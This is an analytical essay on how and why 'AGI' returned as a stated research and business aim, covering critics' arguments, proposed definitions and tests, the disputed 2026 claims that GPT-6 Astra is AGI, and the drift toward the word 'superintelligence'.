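Stigma can disappear suddenly even when private opinions change slowly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in 1978, using the example of a crowd that might riot. Suppose instead that 100 researchers would all like to work on general AI, but each will say so only after enough others have. The boldest needs nobody to go first, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The boldest speaks, which is enough for the next, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the second researcher had been slightly more cautious and needed two others instead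 of one, only the boldest would have spoken.

Real researchers are not lined up so neatly, but the example shows why publicly stating the aim might have spread much faster than privately holding it. Some people who began to talk about AGI after ChatGPT had probably been interested for years. Success, money and famous supporters all made it safer to admit this, so the stigma faded largely because of the other causes. The fading stigma then became a cause itself, because students and investors were more likely to consider AGI after hearing respectable people discuss it.

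If stigma was holding people back, those with the least to lose should have returned first, and they did. Nilsson, McCarthy and Minsky had secure reputations and were near the end of their careers. Hawkins had already made his name with the PalmPilot, and Rosa paid for GoodAI himself.

### The causes and the four dates

The ratings below are judgements about how much each cause contributed at each date.

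| Cause | AGI community, mid-2000s | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | slight | slight | strong | strong |
| Commercial prospects | none | slight | slight | strong |
| Rivalry | none | none | strong | strong |
| Ideas and networks | strong | strong | strong | moderate |
| Fading stigma | none | slight | slight | moderate |

Technical progress contributed to the revival in the mid-2000s mainly because so many of its successes were at narrow tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "AGI" became popular among researchers who were frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue and wanted to return to the field's original goal. Transhumanist ideas influenced Goertzel, but the AAAI symposium of 2004 arose from a complaint about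 a divided field. The "ideas and networks" explanation therefore has to include AI's founding aim as well as transhumanism.

The networks helped fund some of the first AGI companies. Thiel's fund backed both DeepMind and Vicarious, and Vicarious also took money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who became the largest donor to effective altruism. Numenta and GoodAI had other origins, so a few companies would probably have pursued general AI even without the transhumanists. But without them DeepMind, which became by far the most important of these companies, might have struggled to find its first investor.

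At OpenAI, the causes depended on each other. Without deep learning, Sutskever would have had no reason to think that the project could succeed, and Altman would have had no reason to recruit him. Altman and Musk would have had no rival to distrust if DeepMind had not existed. Google's lead would have been an ordinary business matter, and no reason to found a non-profit, without the belief that AGI could decide humanity's future.

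Mark Zuckerberg's change of mind illustrates what drove the surge in interest after ChatGPT. He tried to buy DeepMind in about 2014 and offered more than Google did. According to LessWrong's review, Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. In 2021 Zuckerberg renamed his company Meta after a plan for virtual worlds. Less than three years later, AGI was at the top of the company's agenda, Fortune (2024) reported. The arguments for AGI had been available all along, and he had heard some from Hassabis in person. The new factors were working technology, a product with a huge audience, and competitors who already had both.

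ChatGPT created a market and attracted competitors at the same time, so it is hard to say whether commerce or rivalry mattered more after 2022. A company that wanted only profit and one that feared only its rivals would both have bought more chips and hired more researchers. If the profits disappeared, the first company would stop, but the second would continue for as long as its rivals did.

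## Has the aim changed, or only the words?

The words have changed more than the aim. Some of the people who now build general AI wanted to do so long before it was profitable. But "AGI" has become a loose term. In September 2026, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and Shane Legg, who suggested the name, called such claims premature, yet the two did not necessarily disagree about what any model could do.

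Many AGI researchers and leaders of frontier labs see the revival as a return to the field's founding aim. Critics see it as a new label for commercial machine learning. Others think the aim never went away and only became respectable to mention again.

### Three readings of the revival

Musser writes that Ben Goertzel and other AGI pioneers wanted the field to recover its lost ambition. By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" even for spam filters and voice guides in shopping centres, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

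In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper when he was learning to program. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, because nobody could write down all the rules for intelligent conversation. At Harvard, Brockman asked to do AI research, but the language programs his professors showed him relied on hand-coded rules, and he decided they would never lead to AGI. He went to work for the payments company Stripe instead, and turned to AI in 2015, after deep learning's early successes.

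Critics such as the AI Now Institute think that companies adopted "AGI" mainly to attract money and political support for products they would have sold anyway. The continuity view has fewer explicit defenders. Rodney Brooks comes closest, since he thinks AI researchers were interested in general intelligence all along. Goertzel remembers being thought "a nutcase" in the 1990s, which suggests why other researchers might have kept quiet about that interest.

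These readings lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | Return to the founding aim | New label | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | becomes broader, even where no customer has asked for it | follows whatever sells | changes only as methods improve |
| People | many take up the aim or come back to it | mention AGI mostly when raising money or recruiting | held the aim privately for decades |
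| Definitions | become precise enough for a system to fail | change when that helps the company | matter little |
| Loss of investors | projects continue on a smaller scale | the term disappears | people stop mentioning the aim but keep it |

Brockman fits all three columns to some extent. He has had the aim since his youth, he returned to work on it after years in another industry, and he now sells models. His recollections are weak evidence by themselves, because he gave the interview to promote a new model.

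A decision to sacrifice something would be better evidence of OpenAI's aim, and in 2026 the company gave up its video generator, Sora. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had too little computing power to do everything and wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". OpenAI seems to have given up a narrow product for a general one, but it was also moving towards coding tools and other products for businesses, so a company interested only in revenue might have made the same choice.

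A historian could test the continuity view by comparing what researchers wrote in public with what they wrote in private. Suppose 100 researchers were active in 1995 and their letters survive. If 60 of them discussed general AI in letters but only five mentioned it in grant applications, the aim had persisted mostly in private. If only five mentioned it in either, most of the later interest was new. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and the existing recollections come mainly from people who became famous for pursuing the aim.

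### Is AGI a cover for something else?

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist (2025), argue that the term "AGI" refers to no particular technology and that most definitions suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. In their view, people use "AGI" to inspire awe, as they once used "AI" before marketers overused it.

They think this awe does harm. It leads people to believe that a program good only at predicting words can solve social problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for example, has suggested using AI against traffic jams and homelessness. It also provides an excuse to abandon the existing social contract. Marc Andreessen has predicted that AI will "crash wages" while making goods almost free, and Sam Altman has proposed giving everyone a share of computing power, a variation on universal basic income. The awe also encourages people to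 wait for a machine god that will either save or destroy them.

Hanna and Bender also blame promises of AGI for bad policy, including the House of Representatives' 2025 vote for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 a few weeks after their article appeared, so such promises had less influence in Washington than they feared.

The weakest part of their argument is the claim that language models are good at only one thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that such models were already general, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. A person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak but still play chess or compose music, whereas in language models, he says, linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate. He adds that the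 models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Results since then support him. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days, OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Developers now train these models both to predict text and to solve problems, and the training has worked.

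This reply does not refute Hanna and Bender's complaint about political promises. California's homeless people need houses, and a model's ability to prove theorems does not determine where the state will allow builders to build them.

The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about data-centre emissions by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, and that we should build more data centres because AGI offers the best chance of solving it. The same argument could be used to dismiss any other harm. According to the Institute, earlier promoters of technological fixes had to explain how their technology would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI need only say that it will change everything.

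This reasoning compares the cost of one data centre with the expected value of AGI as a whole, when it should count only the value that data centre adds. If AGI has a 1% chance of bringing benefits worth $1,000 trillion, its expected value is $10 trillion, more than any data centre costs. But if a single data centre raises that chance by one part in a million, its expected benefit is $1 billion, which may be less than it costs. The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can check, and a supporter can always choose larger ones.

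The Institute also worries that talk of AGI gives AI experts authority over subjects they do not know well. It cites a paper in *Nature* that reported more than forty new materials from an automated, AI-guided laboratory. Two materials chemists then pointed out systematic errors in the paper. Similarly, nurses and other workers are described in debates about jobs as people AGI will happen to, although they know most about how AI could fit into their work.

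Not all of the Institute's predictions have held up. It argued that a belief in AGI's inevitability gives governments an excuse to do nothing, but by December 2026 even the Trump administration was telling developers to hire outside safety auditors. It also argued that companies keep investment flowing by presenting AGI as always about to arrive. If that were the whole explanation, companies would never announce that it had arrived.

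Both critiques show that AGI is useful to the companies that promise it. But people can profit from a product they believe in, so this is not evidence that the companies are insincere. OpenAI's leaders were writing to one another about the cost of AGI years before they had a popular product to sell.

### Six traps for researchers

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors are more concerned with research than with business. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they name six traps that make it harder to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes these existing traps worse.

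| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | people who share a word assume they share a goal | news stories that repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition applies |
| Supercharging bad science | vague concepts make claims hard to refute | describing a model's ability to link objects with their surroundings as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | people treat political or ethical choices as technical ones | proposals for a "universal" measure of intelligence |
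| Goal lottery | money, fashion or luck selects the goal | a definition of AGI based on economic value |
| Generality debt | the word "general" postpones decisions about what a system is for | papers that rely on generality without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | a small group chooses goals for everybody | research that only companies with huge computers can do |

The trap about bad science involves the common mistake of confusing exploration with testing. Suppose a new method does better on four of ten benchmarks and worse on six. The researchers could report this as an exploration and suggest a hypothesis for someone to test. If they instead present the method as a step towards AGI, they can decide afterwards that the four successes were the important ones. If they had named the relevant benchmarks in advance, the same results might have counted against their claim.

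Generality debt is a similar problem. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. For example, a model might be general because it can do 500 tasks it was trained for, or because it can learn any new board game after ten matches. A developer who promises only a "general" system never has to say which kind it is, and users find out later.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a variety of goals and methods, and a larger role for users, data workers and experts from other fields in choosing them. They consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as the goal but define it better. They accept that Google DeepMind's 2023 grid avoids some of the traps, and they do not rule out that other definitions could too.

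They still reject this reply for three reasons. People usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term "AGI" has so much cultural weight that even a careful definition would feed hype. And if the field needs an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

The first reason is only partly convincing. DeepMind wanted to build general AI and also built AlphaFold, one of the most useful narrow systems, so a laboratory can have both kinds of goal. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora shows that these goals can also compete for computing power. The paper's best historical example, the long neglect of deep learning while industry invested in expert systems, supports a variety of methods more than a variety of goals, since researchers who all wanted general AI still disagreed about how to build it.

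The point about hype is stronger. Nobody can make executives use a researcher's definition, however good it is.

### A definition that a system can fail

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

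The scheme covers ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories.

This test is a good answer to the charge that nobody can say what would count as AGI, because a system can fail it and the results show where. However, a system with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%, even though it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so they would not call such a system general, but people who see only the total may assume it is close to AGI.

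Giving ten abilities equal weight is also a value judgement. A hospital might care far more about memory than speed. The definition therefore avoids the traps of false consensus and irrefutable claims better than it avoids the trap of presumed neutrality.

Hendrycks's definition has not ended the argument either. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus helped write the definition but judged Astra by ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Several of the tasks, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery, look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts, which is somewhat unfair because the bet dates from 2024, before the definition or Astra existed. But Marcus's choice of test shows that even people who have agreed on a definition may not use it.

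### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told Stratechery that the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but that it had not happened that way.

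Reporters asked whether the announcement was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, a declaration would have had to satisfy an independent panel. That requirement no longer applied, so the announcement was much weaker evidence than a declaration under those terms would have been.

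Siegler concluded that Brockman was in effect calling AGI a marketing term. Shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI extremely poorly defined and almost called it an irrelevant marketing term, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had fewer doubts, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) highlights the rest of his post, where he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would soon be ready. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

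It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI and complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Legg, who called such claims premature on 16 September, helps direct the DeepMind Institute, which defines AGI unusually strictly. He works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he was not a neutral judge. But his employer published its graded scale of AGI in 2023, long before it had any reason to belittle Astra.

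These events fit the "new label" reading better than any others in the revival. Two executives announced AGI without defining it, at a time that suited their sales. Their announcements do not show that the engineers who built Astra had a different aim from the one OpenAI had stated since 2018.

### Does Astra pass the proposed tests?

The AGI Society, which runs the conference and journal of the original AGI community, examined these claims a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, though it pointed out that none of them is generally accepted.

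The AGI Society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models for some of the older tests. One is Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must tell them apart. Another is the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. A reader who accepts Turing's test could conclude that machines reached the goal before Astra.

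Astra's results varied widely. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which contains complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office processes. 吴 infers from these scores that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check, but often fails when a task is long and its goal is vague.

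Reliability matters too. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only about 70 minutes if 80% was required. An employer who can discard half of the results might therefore think Astra very capable, while one who needs most jobs done correctly would have to check on it every hour or so.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. A different OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not make Astra more general.

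### One test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored 0.5% in an early ranking cited by R&D World.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, which, as Willison explains, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses it when it becomes too long.

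The first condition is like making a chess player leave the room after every move and bring back only a page of notes. The second is like letting the same player stay at the board. The player will usually play better in the second condition, without being more talented.

The adapter helped so much that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The high-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with about $26,000. Still, the article's title overstates the adapter's role, since Willison describes the adapter as preserving work that Astra has already done.

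The Next Web is right that many reports, including its own, made an unfair comparison. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had used the standard harness. When both models used the same harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, not thirteen.

Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. A customer buys a complete system, including its memory, so the higher score is more relevant to what the product can do. A researcher comparing models from different companies needs to give them all the same harness.

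Neither score shows whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize called the result a step change in capability but said perfect scores would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are limited and predictable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had worried that ARC's tests would become another target for companies to chase. The publicity around the 99.9% score suggests they were right, although the rise from almost nothing in a few months was also real progress.

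### How the verdict changes with the definition

The verdicts below are judgements based on the published results.

| Definition or test | Relevant evidence | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks | the language models of 2023 already qualified | yes |
| Lowest level of Google DeepMind's 2023 grid | the same | yes |
| Turing's imitation game | results from earlier GPT models | probably |
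| Efficient learning of new skills | fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | in these games, but not shown elsewhere |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on professional tasks, 41.4% on office processes | not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten difficult tasks | the published results do not cover most of the ten | not shown |
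| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | requires a robot | no |
| DeepMind Institute: all human cognitive capabilities | current systems still fail at some basic tasks | no |

The definition OpenAI adopted in 2018 is among those Astra has not met. Huxiu reports that an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily. One shop proves little, but running a business is the kind of work OpenAI's charter refers to.

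Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is evidence that the word is vague, whatever the state of the technology. A system could outperform every person at every desk job, and people who require a robot body or consciousness would still deny that it was AGI. So the disagreement does not show that AGI has yet to arrive, though Huxiu suggests it does, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the argument.

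Some disagreement would remain even if researchers agreed on a list of tasks. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. Current models learn from much of the internet. On this view, it also matters how a system acquired its abilities, which a list of completed tasks doesn't show.

### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

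As more people say that AGI has arrived or is close, companies have begun to name a more distant goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said at the White House that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal". He said the goal was artificial superintelligence, which would solve problems that people had never imagined solving. Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba also adopted the word "superintelligence" that year.

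Others use the terms almost interchangeably. When Stratechery asked Altman what united OpenAI's many projects, he said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, while others mean that a machine is conscious or has a soul.

Hanna and Bender's argument helps to explain this. If "AGI" replaced "AI" because overuse had made the older term dull, "superintelligence" may now be replacing "AGI" for the same reason. The new term also gives companies another goal once they have announced reaching the old one, which means that much of the AI Now Institute's argument about investment still holds.

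But the founders of the AGI community always expected machines to go beyond the human level and saw superintelligence as the next stage of the same project, so a change of emphasis as AI improved would not be surprising. The word "superintelligence" alone cannot show which explanation is right in a particular case, since Safe Superintelligence uses it for its only goal and Microsoft uses it for systems in specific domains.

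The change creates a practical problem for anyone who counts words. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 company documents from each of two years, with these invented results:

| Documents containing | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" only | 80 | 50 | |
| "superintelligence" only | 10 | 60 | |
| both terms | 10 | 30 | |
| "AGI", with or without the other | 90 | 80 | −11% |
| "superintelligence", with or without the other | 20 | 90 | +350% |
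| at least one of the terms | 100 | 140 | +40% |

Searching only for "AGI" would suggest that interest had fallen slightly, while searching only for "superintelligence" would suggest that it had risen sharply. Adding the two counts would overstate the rise, at 55% (from 110 to 170), because documents that use both terms would be counted twice. The number of documents that use at least one of the terms rose by 40%, and is a better measure than the others.

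Even that number is reliable only if the words keep their meanings. If 40 of the documents from 2026 used "superintelligence" only because it had become the American government's official name for AI, the corrected total would be 100, the same as in 2024. Similarly, if a company used "AGI" in 2024 to mean matching human abilities and in 2026 to mean far exceeding them, the count would stay the same even though the company's stated aim had changed.

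Reading a random sample of documents from each year would catch such shifts in meaning. The sample should include some that use neither term, since Anthropic, for example, prefers "powerful AI".
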